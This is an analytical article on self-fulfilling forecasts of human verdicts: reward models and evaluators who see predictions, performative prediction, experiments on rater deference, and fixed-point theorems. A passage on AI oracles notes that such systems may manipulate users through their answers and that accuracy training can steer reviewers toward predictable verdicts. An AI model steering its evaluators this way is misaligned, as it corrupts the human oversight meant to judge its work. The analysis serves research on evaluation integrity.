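# Self-fulfilling predictions of human judgement when the judge sees the forecast

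## Predicting a judge who can read the prediction

A self-fulfilling prediction of human judgement is a forecast of someone's verdict that turns out right because that person read it before deciding. Economists and sociologists have worried about such forecasts since the first half of the twentieth century, mostly in markets, banking and elections. The same problem now arises in AI development, because developers train models to predict how a human evaluator will judge a piece of work, and the evaluator often sees the prediction before judging.

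Suppose a company uses one model to draft replies to its customers, and a human reviewer approves or rejects each draft. A second model forecasts the reviewer's decision, and the reviewer sees the forecast, "chance of approval, 90%", beside the draft. Without the forecast, the reviewer would approve about six in ten drafts of this kind. Seeing the 90% makes the reviewer more likely to dismiss a small doubt as fussiness, so approvals go up. If they rise to nine in ten, the forecast was exactly right, and checking it against the records will reveal no error. But a forecast of 30% might also have been exactly right, because it could have lowered approvals to three in ten.

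### How the forecast gets onto the screen

Much of what people want from an AI system has no answer key, so someone has to judge whether a reply was helpful or a summary was fair. Training needs far more of these judgements than people can supply. Developers therefore usually train a reward model on a sample of human ratings to predict the rating a person would give, and then train the main system on the predicted ratings. The raters do not always know that they are rating. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a pipeline that treats each reply a user sends to a coding assistant as an implicit verdict on the assistant's previous turn, and uses another language model to judge whether that verdict was favourable.

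Some developers want an imitation evaluator for its own sake. In *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score generated videos of robots and hands handling objects, from 1 to 5, on physical plausibility and on whether the video follows its instruction. In the last stage of training, the model earned a reward of 1 when its score exactly matched the reference score and 0 otherwise, so it was rewarded only for predicting the evaluator.

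Ma and colleagues produced the reference scores for the training videos by averaging the scores of three commercial models into a draft, which human annotators then reviewed and revised. They produced nearly 25,000 training scores this way, so the new model learned to predict the scores people give after seeing a prediction of those scores. For the test set, they instead had one annotator label each video, a second review it independently, and an expert settle the final score.

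The human labels used to test automated judges can come from reviewers who have seen a machine's suggestion. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, for checking applications such as an HR chatbot. Its review screen displays a suggested label from a first-pass AI judge, along with the passages that judge highlighted. To guard against automation bias (the habit of going along with a machine's suggestion), reviewers have to pick a label themselves instead of clicking "approve" or "reject", but they still see the suggestion. The system sets up three candidate judges for each criterion, and only those that agree well enough with the reviewers' labels count towards the final score. If the suggested label sways reviewers, it will also raise their measured agreement with a candidate that resembles the first-pass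 judge.

A model's suggestions do influence reviewers, at least sometimes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found that such suggestions significantly changed the distribution of annotators' labels. The feedback loop is complete when a model's own predictions influence the people whose feedback it then learns from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, lists this arrangement among the field's current extensions. Neither project above fully completes the loop, since the drafts in *RoboJudge* came from three other models, not the one in training.

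### Private and public predictions

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect the outcome, from public ones, which can. Many predictions of human judgement are private. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), for instance, covers a model that reads a fan's written survey comments and estimates the 0–10 rating the same fan gave for the overall experience. The estimate cannot change the rating, which has already been recorded. The forecast on the reviewer's screen is public in the relevant sense even if only the reviewer ever reads it, because the reviewer produces the outcome.

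*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gave the best-known name to a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. For example, depositors who hear that a sound bank is failing rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail. The evaluator's case is a little wider, because a forecast can help bring about what it predicts even if it wasn't false to begin with.

*Performative prediction* is the standard machine learning term for any setting where a prediction influences the outcome it is about. The term comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which opens with the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

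### The response function

Let p be the forecast probability of approval shown to the evaluator, and let f(p) be the probability that the evaluator approves after seeing it. The function f is the *response function*, and its *slope* is the change in the probability of approval per unit change in the forecast. A slope of 0 means that the evaluator ignores the forecast, and a slope of 0.5 means that raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the probability of approval by 5. The *unaided verdict* is the judgement the evaluator would give without seeing a forecast, or the probability of approval in that case. A *fixed point* is a forecast for which f(p) = p, so it is accurate once the evaluator has seen it.

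The simplest useful example is an evaluator who averages. Write j for the unaided verdict and w for the weight the evaluator gives to the prediction:

f(p) = (1 − w)j + wp

The slope of this response is w everywhere. To find the fixed points, set f(p) equal to p and take wp from both sides, which leaves (1 − w)p = (1 − w)j. If w is below 1, dividing by 1 − w gives p = j, so the only self-confirming prediction is the unaided verdict. If w equals 1, both sides are zero whatever p is, and every prediction confirms itself. With the reviewer from the opening, whose unaided approval rate is 0.6, the numbers come out like this:

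| Prediction on screen | Approval, w = 0 | Approval, w = 0.5 | Approval, w = 0.9 | Approval, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the same linear response in its simulations, written in terms of its slope and fixed point. Real evaluators may not respond linearly, and a nonlinear response can have several separate fixed points. A reviewer who distrusts the machine may have a negative w and approve less as the forecast rises. In the linear model, j is still the only fixed point, but any other forecast now pushes the verdict away from the forecast.

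In practice, w = 0.9 is hard to tell apart from w = 1, even though the first has one fixed point and the second has infinitely many. The gap between the forecast and the result is (1 − w)(p − j), which shrinks as w grows. At w = 0.5, a forecast of 0.9 leads to an approval rate of 0.75, and about 35 reviews of similar drafts are enough to detect the 15-point miss at two standard errors. At w = 0.9, the same forecast misses by only 3 points, and detecting that takes about 500 reviews. A developer with a modest amount of data and a deferential reviewer could easily mistake a forecast for a self-confirming one when it is 30 points away from the reviewer's own opinion.

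We also can't tell from the records what that opinion was. Suppose the screen shows 0.9 and the reviewer approves 75% of the drafts. This fits a reviewer with j = 0.6 and w = 0.5, one with j = 0.75 who never looks at the forecast, and one with j = 0.15 and w = 0.8, who would have rejected most of the drafts if left alone. Showing different forecasts on comparable drafts would distinguish these reviewers, if the straight-line assumption holds. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) raises a similar objection to Grunberg and Modigliani's result: a correct public prediction may exist, but to state it the forecaster has to know the whole response, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never find that out.

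### Scoring the forecast

The natural way to measure a predictor's success at stating probabilities during training is a scoring rule, which assigns points based on the stated probability and the outcome. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if stating the true probability, whatever it is, scores higher on average than stating anything else. Strictly proper rules are common in machine learning. For example, the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models is the logarithmic score, a strictly proper rule, with the sign flipped.

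The quadratic score is easier to do by hand. For a stated approval probability p it awards

- 2p − p² − (1 − p)² points if the reviewer approves, and
- 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² points if the reviewer rejects.

If the true chance of approval is 0.7, a forecaster who states 0.7 scores 0.82 on an approval and 0.02 on a rejection, for an average of 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. Overstating the chance as 0.9 raises the score on an approval to 0.98 but lowers the score on a rejection to −0.62, so the average drops to 0.50. Hedging at 0.5 also averages 0.50. In general, a report that is off by d lowers the average score by 2d², so the forecaster does best by reporting the true chance.

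All of this assumes that the 0.7 stays fixed. Once the reviewer reads the forecast, changing the forecast also changes the chance of approval, and "the best-scoring report" can mean two things. A prediction p is *performatively stable* if no other number would score better against f(p), the approval rate that results from forecasting p. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best report against a fixed rate f(p) is f(p) itself, so p is stable exactly when p = f(p). For a single probability, stable predictions and fixed points are therefore the same thing, as Oesterheld and colleagues note. A prediction is *performatively optimal* if it scores best when its effect on the reviewer is taken into account, and such a prediction is usually not a fixed point.

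In *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the field's founding paper, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two ways a predictor can reach a low error. It can learn how people currently behave, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

### Why accuracy does not pick the verdict

Fixed points are worth wanting because readers can at least rely on them. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if nothing limits the gap between the stated probability and the real one, a reader cannot conclude anything useful from the forecast.

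A perfectly accurate forecast may still lead to a bad outcome. With the fully deferential reviewer (w = 1), a forecast of 0.9 produces approvals nine times in ten, and a forecast of 0.1 produces them one time in ten. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, and both earn an average quadratic score of 0.82. But the company sends out nearly every draft under the first forecast and throws nearly every draft away under the second, and the score does not measure whether the drafts were any good. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) uses a medical example in which the patient's true diagnosis does not depend on any prediction, but the developer sees only how well the model agrees with the doctors' labels. Several stable points can exist, some closer to the truth than others, and agreement with the labels does not show which ones are closer.

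Perdomo (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. He proves that a forecaster can always find public predictions efficiently that are accurate, in a precise statistical sense, however people respond. He then builds a case where such predictions stay near one half, the outcomes are coin flips, and the forecasts explain none of the variation. In the same case, a forecast of 0 or 1 would have cut the squared error from about 0.25 to 0.01 by making one outcome nearly certain.

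Perdomo counts that as the better result. This is much less clear when the forecast is of human judgement. A reviewer who has become almost perfectly predictable because they decide every case by what the screen shows no longer supplies the human judgement the developer wanted. But the reviewer's unaided verdict isn't necessarily correct either. If the predictor detected an error in the draft that the reviewer missed, moving towards the forecast improves the reviewer's judgement.

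Sometimes a forecast is useful because it leads people to stop it from coming true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions or makes predictions, for a list of future risks so that people can prevent them. Researchers became interested in oracles as a way to use a powerful AI without letting it act in the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, warned that answering is itself a way of acting, since most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through their answers. A model that shows a reviewer approval forecasts is, in a small way, an oracle. If the reviewer defers to the forecasts, training that rewards accuracy is enough to create the problem, even if the model has no motive to manipulate.

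Two questions remain. When a developer shows predictions to the judge, collects the verdicts and trains on them, does the process reach a self-confirming prediction, and if so, which one? And can the developer do better than accept whatever results, for example by hiding the forecast from the judge or by deliberately choosing among the self-confirming forecasts?

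## How far shown predictions move human judgements

The slope of the response, meaning how much a judgement moves per unit change in the forecast shown, determines whether there is one self-confirming forecast or many. Experimenters can measure it by showing comparable people different forecasts for the same item. The slope was between about 0.1 and 0.35 in laboratory studies of television programmes and jokes. A rougher estimate is about 0.3 for people who check facts with an AI's help.

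### Forecasts of a person's own rating

Recommender systems predict how many stars a user will give an item, and many display the prediction where the user enters the rating. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, ran experiments with users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In one experiment, users re-rated films they had rated before, and the researchers altered some of the displayed predictions to differ from the earlier ratings. Users tended to move towards the altered number. According to innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad*, a press notice on the work, some switched from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse. In another experiment, users rating films for the first time leaned towards the displayed prediction whether or not the researchers had skewed it.

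When no prediction appeared, users mostly repeated their old ratings, so the movement seen with predictions wasn't just people changing their minds over time. But the researchers altered the re-rating predictions only by one rating point, up or down, so we can't tell whether the effect grows gradually as a forecast gets further from a person's own view or appears only once it is far enough away.

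Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ran three experiments that come closer to measuring a full response function (*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, 2011). In the first, 206 people watched an episode of a sitcom they had never seen and rated it from 1 to 5. Most also saw a made-up forecast of their own rating, either 1.5 or 4.5. Among those who saw a confidently worded forecast before the episode, the average rating was 3.48 with the high forecast and 2.78 with the low one. A 3-point difference in the forecast therefore moved the average rating by 0.70, a slope of 0.23.

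We can use these figures to check the averaging evaluator from the previous section. The straight line through the two results is f(p) = 2.43 + 0.233p, which has its fixed point at 3.17. If the response is a straight line, 3.17 is therefore the only forecast that would have come true. It is almost the same as the 3.22 that people gave the episode when they saw no forecast.

The second experiment used a working recommender. Each of 197 people watched a programme that was new to them, and most saw either the system's unaltered forecast or one raised or lowered by 1.5 points. Ratings averaged 0.40 above the unaltered forecast when people saw the raised one and 0.12 below it when they saw the lowered one, a change of about 0.17 points per point of shift. Ratings averaged 0.13 above the unaltered forecast among people who saw it and 0.14 above it among people who saw no forecast, so showing a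 nearly accurate forecast had no visible effect on the average.

For the third experiment, Adomavicius and colleagues had 61 people rate 50 jokes so that the recommender could learn their taste. Each person then rated 40 more jokes with a forecast beside each one. Ten of the forecasts were honest, and the researchers had raised or lowered the other thirty by up to 1.5 points. Average ratings moved like this:

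| Alteration of the forecast | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating minus honest forecast | −0.53 | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

The overall slope is 0.35. Even the steepest step between neighbouring columns, from 0 to +0.5, has a slope of only 0.54. The later journal article on these experiments, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, describes the effect as continuous and linear.

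The effect varied widely between people. Each participant's correlation between the alteration to the forecast and the resulting movement in the rating averaged 0.37, but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. With about 30 altered forecasts per person, someone who ignored them could easily produce a correlation of −0.27 by chance, so the lowest value is weak evidence of defiance. A correlation of 0.87 is much harder to get by chance, which indicates that at least one participant followed the forecasts closely.

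### A stranger's vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor studied a related signal, the votes of other readers, on an unnamed news site. Over five months they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments. A planted up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate the comment favourably, MIT News reports, and raised its average rating by 25%. A planted down-vote led to more down-votes but also to extra up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting it, and the two effects cancelled out.

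Planted votes could lead to more favourable votes by changing people's opinions or by attracting different voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team followed the same users over time to check whether the mix of voters had changed. They found little sign that the planted votes attracted a different kind of voter, and concluded that changed opinions account for at least part of the effect.

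We can't calculate a slope from the 32% because it is a relative increase. It would be 1.6 percentage points from a starting rate of 5%, and 16 from a starting rate of 50%. A stranger's vote also isn't a forecast of the reader's own judgement. But the experiment shows that people can respond differently to good and bad news about an item, and when they do, a straight line will misdescribe their responses.

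Responses in the television experiments were also uneven, but not consistently in one direction. In the first, the low forecast moved people more than the high one. In the second, the two effects were about equal overall, but the high forecast had the larger effect among people who watched the same comedy. The news site also had positive herding in politics and business but none in economics or IT. A slope measured on one kind of material may therefore not hold for another.

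### Raters who see an AI's verdict

Schroeder and colleagues tested people whose work is much closer to an AI evaluator's, recruiting 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism" about vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. In the main experiment, majorities working without help chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested. When the annotators could see the suggestions, majorities chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them.

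Much of that jump may come from the voting rule. If each annotator independently accepts a suggested label with probability 0.45, a majority of five accepts it 41% of the time. If that probability rises to 0.70, the majority accepts it 84% of the time. A rise of 25 points in each annotator's acceptance rate can therefore produce a rise of more than 40 points in the panel's. This is only a rough guide, because real labels differ in how easy they are to accept. The experiment also compares a suggestion only with no suggestion, not with a different suggestion for the same excerpt, so it doesn't yield a true slope.

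The effect on measured accuracy was still large. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 score (a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.47 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. One theme, people basing vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 occurrences without suggestions to 19 with them. Anyone using the assisted labels to study the community would have formed a different idea of what its members cared about.

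Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied which parts of an AI's output influence human judgements. Their raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. A separate fact-checking model searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Ten separate groups of about 72 raters saw different parts of this output, or none of it.

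The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 62% or lower. The model was right on only 60.5% of these, while raters without help were right 67.3% of the time. Splitting the sentences by whether the model's verdict was correct gives the following accuracy for the raters:

| What raters saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
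| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the last group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Since there were only two possible answers, a rater who was wrong where the model was wrong had almost always agreed with it. Agreement with the model's verdict therefore rose by about 15 points where the model was right and about 16 where it was wrong, so the raters were no better at resisting its mistakes than its correct answers.

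If showing "accurate" raises the chance that a rater chooses "accurate" by about 15 points, and showing "inaccurate" lowers it by the same amount, then switching the displayed verdict changes the chance by about 30 points. Treating the two verdicts as forecasts of 1 and 0 gives a slope of about 0.3. This is a rough estimate, because the experiment didn't switch verdicts on the same sentence. Raters also saw the model's arguments, so the estimate reflects the combined effect of the verdict and the arguments.

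### Knowing that a machine has predicted you

In the experiments so far, people saw a particular prediction or suggestion. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested what happens when people know only that a prediction exists. Participants played a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The prediction had already fixed the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone.

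In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel filled the box. In a larger second study, 42–45% took only Box B with the AI and 15% with a random process. There was no real predictor, and participants received no information about the supposed AI's accuracy, which they later estimated at about 62% on average.

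Naito and Shirado interpret the extra one-box choices as evidential reasoning, which treats one's own choice as a clue to what the AI must have predicted. If the predictor is right with probability a, then under evidential reasoning Box B alone is worth 3a dollars and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − a), so taking one box is better only when a is above two thirds. The average belief was slightly below that. Some people presumably believed the predictor was more accurate, but those who took one box and those who took both gave similar estimates.

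A further study followed 201 people through five rounds, with feedback after each one. The AI always "predicted" one box for half of them and two boxes for the other half. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its policy never changed. Naito and Shirado call this pattern self-fulfilling, but much of it has a simpler explanation, which is that people learned from their payoffs. When the AI always predicted two boxes, Box B was always empty, so people who chose only Box B earned nothing that round and had an obvious reason to switch. A forecast of approval doesn't come with payoffs like these.

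The other half of the experiment is more relevant to defiance. When the AI always predicted one box, participants who contradicted it earned $4 instead of $3. They had five rounds to discover this, but the share taking one box stayed flat. However, they never saw the prediction before choosing, so they couldn't knowingly set out to prove it wrong. The corrected down-votes on the news site are closer to open defiance, because readers there saw a verdict and voted against it.

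Announcing a predictor's accuracy can also affect how people behave. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which people who hear that a predictor is 70% accurate behave in a way that limits any predictor to 65%. If 65% is announced instead, the limit drops to 60%, and this continues until 50% is the only accuracy that can be announced truthfully. A developer who prints "this forecast is right 90% of the time" on the reviewer's screen is also making a second public prediction, about the accuracy of the forecast.

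### Why people move, and what changes the slope

People might follow a forecast because of anchoring, because they are learning from it, or because deferring to it saves effort. Anchoring occurs when a number pulls a later estimate towards it, even when the number carries no information. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic demonstration, which Adomavicius and colleagues recount, the number a wheel of fortune landed on influenced people's guesses about facts such as how many African countries were in the United Nations.

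If anchoring alone explained the effect of forecasts, it wouldn't matter how reliable the forecaster seemed. In the first television experiment, some people read that their forecast was tentative and came from a system in early development. Their ratings differed by only 0.25 points between the high and low forecasts, a slope of 0.08 instead of 0.23. The researchers conclude that perceived reliability matters. It probably does, but this evidence is weak. The two effects differ by 0.45 points with a standard error of about 0.35, so chance could easily account for the gap.

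Learning from a forecast is often reasonable. People in these experiments generally had no way of knowing that researchers had altered the number, and a real forecast based on their past ratings would have been informative. How far a sensible person should move depends on whether they or the model is more accurate. On the 280 difficult sentences, the raters were right 67.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. If their errors were independent, a rater who disagreed with the model should have put the chance that their own answer was right at about 57%.

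But across all 1,918 sentences in the main evaluation, the model was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. By the same calculation, the model is right about 70% of the time when the two disagree. A rater who knew both track records and could not tell easy sentences from hard ones should have adopted the model's verdict every time. When a judgement has a correct answer, an evaluator who learns sensibly can therefore end up deferring completely, with a slope of 1. The argument is weaker when the developer wants the evaluator's own preference, because the forecast is then only evidence of what the evaluator would have said anyway.

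People may also defer to a forecast to avoid the work of checking it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which over-reliance reflected a trade-off between effort and accuracy, but their own results don't fit this explanation very well. They offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right, and raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the model got wrong. The annotators in the labelling experiment didn't save time either. They averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. If saving effort matters, judgements should move more with the forecast under time pressure, but none of these experiments varied the time allowed.

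Arguments shown with a verdict seem to increase its influence. When raters saw only the model's overall verdict, their accuracy fell on the sentences the model got wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount. The fall was significant when they also saw either the model's confidence or its evidence and reasoning. The confidence result is surprising because the model's confidence never exceeded 62% on these sentences, which should have made raters more cautious about its verdicts.

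Showing raters only search results and quotations, without the model's verdict, worked better. These raters did better than unaided raters where the model was right, and no worse where it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments also avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the arguments because there was so much text. By a later round, the raters had become better at the task, but seeing the model's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now lowered their overall accuracy on the difficult sentences.

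Asking people to decide first can also reduce over-reliance, according to earlier work that Jain and colleagues review. Seeing the item before the forecast may not be enough. In the television experiment, people who saw the forecast after the episode but before rating it shifted their ratings almost as much as people who saw it beforehand, with slopes of 0.18 and 0.23. Even a recorded judgement offers limited protection if the person can revise it. The MovieLens users had all rated the films before, and they still shifted their ratings when they rated them again.

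People can also lose trust in a bad predictor. Cosley and colleagues found that users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions and were less satisfied with it. Over time, this loss of trust should make people's judgements move less in response to an inaccurate forecaster. It protects much less against self-fulfilling forecasts, because they keep turning out right.

### From slopes to self-confirming forecasts

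The estimates, all of which describe average responses, are these:

| Setting | Change in forecast | Change in judgement | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, tentative forecast | 3 points | 0.25 points | 0.08 |
| Programmes chosen by a recommender | 3 points | 0.52 points | 0.17 |
| Sitcom, confident forecast after viewing | 3 points | 0.55 points | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, confident forecast before viewing | 3 points | 0.70 points | 0.23 |
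| Jokes | 3 points | 1.06 points | 0.35 |
| Fact-checking, verdict with arguments | "inaccurate" to "accurate" | about 30 percentage points | about 0.3 |

If the slope stays below 1 everywhere, there is only one fixed point, as the next section proves. On these figures, an average rater who sees a forecast far from their own view will move towards it but stop well short. At a slope of 0.35, their verdict still differs from the forecast by 65% of the original distance, and a developer with a reasonable number of verdicts should notice the error.

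An individual reviewer can be far from average, however, with a slope so close to 1 that it is hard to tell from full deference. A reviewer could also have a trust threshold. For example, a reviewer who approves 60% of drafts unaided might give most forecasts little weight but accept any forecast of 90% or more, assuming that such a confident system must have a good reason. For this reviewer, a forecast of 60% is self-fulfilling, and so is every forecast of 90% or more. The joke experiment found no significant sign of such jumps in individual participants, but it could easily have missed them because it used only five jokes per person at each alteration. It also never moved a forecast more than 1.5 points from the honest one.

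A small shift in opinion can change a yes-or-no verdict in a borderline case. Suppose a reviewer forms a rating from 1 to 5 and approves anything above a cutoff, and suppose a forecast of approval from 0% to 100% influences that rating as a forecast from 1 to 5 stars would. In the joke experiment, ratings varied around the forecast with a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. If they follow a bell curve, a slope of 0.35 in ratings becomes a slope of 4 × 0.35 × 0.4 / 0.95, or about 0.59, in the probability of approving a borderline draft. (The 4 is the length of the rating scale, and 0.4 is the height of the standard bell curve at its peak.) For a more consistent reviewer, with a standard deviation below about 0.56 points, the slope would exceed 1.

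Panel voting makes the response even steeper. Suppose five reviewers see the same forecast of the panel's decision, vote independently, and approve the draft if at least three are in favour. If each reviewer is equally likely to approve or reject, raising everyone's chance of approving by 1 percentage point raises the panel's by almost 1.9 points. A slope of 0.59 for each reviewer would therefore give the panel a slope of about 1.1. Under these assumptions, forecasts of roughly 20%, 50% and 80% would all be self-fulfilling, even though no reviewer comes close to following the forecast completely.

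## When several predictions confirm themselves

The panel of five reviewers had three self-fulfilling forecasts for the same draft. Economists started with the more basic worry that a public forecast might never come true. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that people would react to any authoritative economic forecast and so spoil it. If the forecaster allowed for the reaction, people would react to the corrected forecast, and the corrections would never end.

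### At least one, if the response is continuous

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election polls, answered Morgenstern with the same result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it as the Grunberg-Modigliani-Simon theorem. The theorem requires only that the response is continuous, meaning that approvals never jump when the forecast changes slightly.

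Simon's argument can be shown on a graph with the forecast p on the horizontal axis and the resulting approval rate f(p) on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. A forecast is self-confirming where the curve meets the diagonal, because there f(p) = p. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because f(0) can't be less than 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) can't be more than 1. If f is continuous, the curve has no jumps, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

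Even when a correct forecast exists, a forecaster may not reach it by repeated correction. Suppose a reviewer who sees a forecast p approves at a rate of f(p) = 1 − p. A forecast of 0.8 produces an approval rate of 0.2, and correcting the forecast to 0.2 produces a rate of 0.8. The corrections alternate between these two values forever, although a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani complained that the philosopher Roger Buck, who had started from this endless chain of corrections, misunderstood their theorem. They had proved that a correct public forecast exists, not that anyone could find it.

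Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts made of several numbers. If a reviewer can approve a draft, reject it or send it back for changes, the forecast consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The reviewer's actual probabilities after seeing the forecast are also a point in that triangle. Brouwer proved that if the second point changes continuously with the first, the two coincide for at least one forecast, and that forecast confirms itself. The same holds if a reviewer sees twenty forecasts at once and each one affects their opinion of the other drafts.

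### Only one, if the slope stays below 1

If forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 were both self-confirming, raising the forecast from 0.3 to 0.7 would raise approvals by the same 40 percentage points, so the slope would average 1 over that range. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, no two forecasts can both be self-confirming, so a continuous response has exactly one self-confirming forecast.

For forecasts made of several numbers, Oesterheld and colleagues use Banach's fixed-point theorem. The theorem requires the response to bring any two forecasts closer together by at least some fixed proportion, which rules out steep negative slopes as well as steep positive ones. With a single probability, a steep negative slope does not prevent the self-fulfilling forecast from being unique.

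A response curve with a slope above 1 somewhere can have several fixed points, but it doesn't have to. The curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it must cross an odd number of times, leaving aside curves that only touch the diagonal or meet it at a corner of the square. The crossings alternate between downward ones, where the slope is below 1, and upward ones, where it is above 1.

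### A reviewer with three self-confirming forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with three crossings. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The same formula can describe a reviewer's probability of approving a draft:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points, with slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 respectively. For the same draft and the same reviewer, a forecast of either 10% or 90% would be right.

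Letting the averaging reviewer's weight w grow with the forecaster's confidence does not produce such a curve. As long as w stays below 1, the unaided verdict j remains the only fixed point, however much w varies.

A different kind of trust does produce the curve. Suppose that the reviewer sometimes simply adopts whichever verdict the forecast favours, and otherwise decides alone. Write t for the chance of adopting the favoured verdict. The approval rate is then (1 − t)j for forecasts below 50% and (1 − t)j + t for forecasts above 50%. A forecast of exactly 50% favours neither verdict, so t is 0 there and the approval rate is the unaided one, which the formula puts at 47.6%. Working backwards from the formula gives t for every other forecast:

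| Forecast shown | Approval rate | Chance of adopting the favoured verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 83% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 79% |
| 20% | 15.8% | 67% |
| 30% | 24.6% | 48% |
| 40% | 35.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 47.6% | 0% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 24% |
| 70% | 71.8% | 46% |
| 80% | 82.1% | 66% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 81% |
| 100% | 94.6% | 90% |

This is a fairly ordinary pattern of trust. The reviewer ignores a forecast of 50%. Their willingness to follow a forecast rises by roughly 24 points for every 10 points the forecast moves away from 50%, then levels off near 0% and 100%.

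The middle of the table is realistic, at least for verdicts that come with arguments. When Jain and colleagues' raters saw the AI's verdict with its arguments, switching the verdict would have changed their answers by roughly 30 points. That effect is t in the model above, so t was roughly 30%. The AI's confidence in those cases was at most 62%, and the curve requires a t of only about 24% at a forecast of 60%. Because those difficult sentences included no confident verdicts, we can't tell from them whether t climbs to 80% when the forecast reaches 90%.

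The averaging reviewer's unaided approval rate confirms itself when shown as the forecast, but this reviewer's does not. Left alone, this reviewer approves 47.6% of such drafts. If the developer learns that figure and puts it on the screen, approvals fall to 44.6%, because a forecast below 50% leans slightly towards rejection and the reviewer sometimes follows it. None of the three self-confirming forecasts therefore matches the reviewer's unaided approval rate.

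The fixed points also differ in whether a nearby forecast produces an approval rate closer to the fixed point or further from it. Close to a fixed point, the approval rate's distance from it is about the forecast's distance multiplied by the slope. Near 0.9, a forecast of 0.88 gives an approval rate of 0.887, which is closer. Near 0.6, a forecast of 0.62 gives 0.624 and a forecast of 0.58 gives 0.575, both further away. Fixed points like 0.1 and 0.9 are called *attracting*, and those like 0.6 are called *repelling*. The distinction matters once a developer starts correcting forecasts to match the verdicts, which the next section takes up.

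It takes a lot of data to tell which forecasts confirm themselves, because every forecast from 10% to 100% is within 5.4 points of the approval rate it produces. By the two-standard-error rule used earlier, it takes about 250 reviews of similar drafts to show that a forecast of 30% is wrong, and about 1,700 for a forecast of 50%. Most of the scale would look self-confirming to a developer with a few hundred verdicts.

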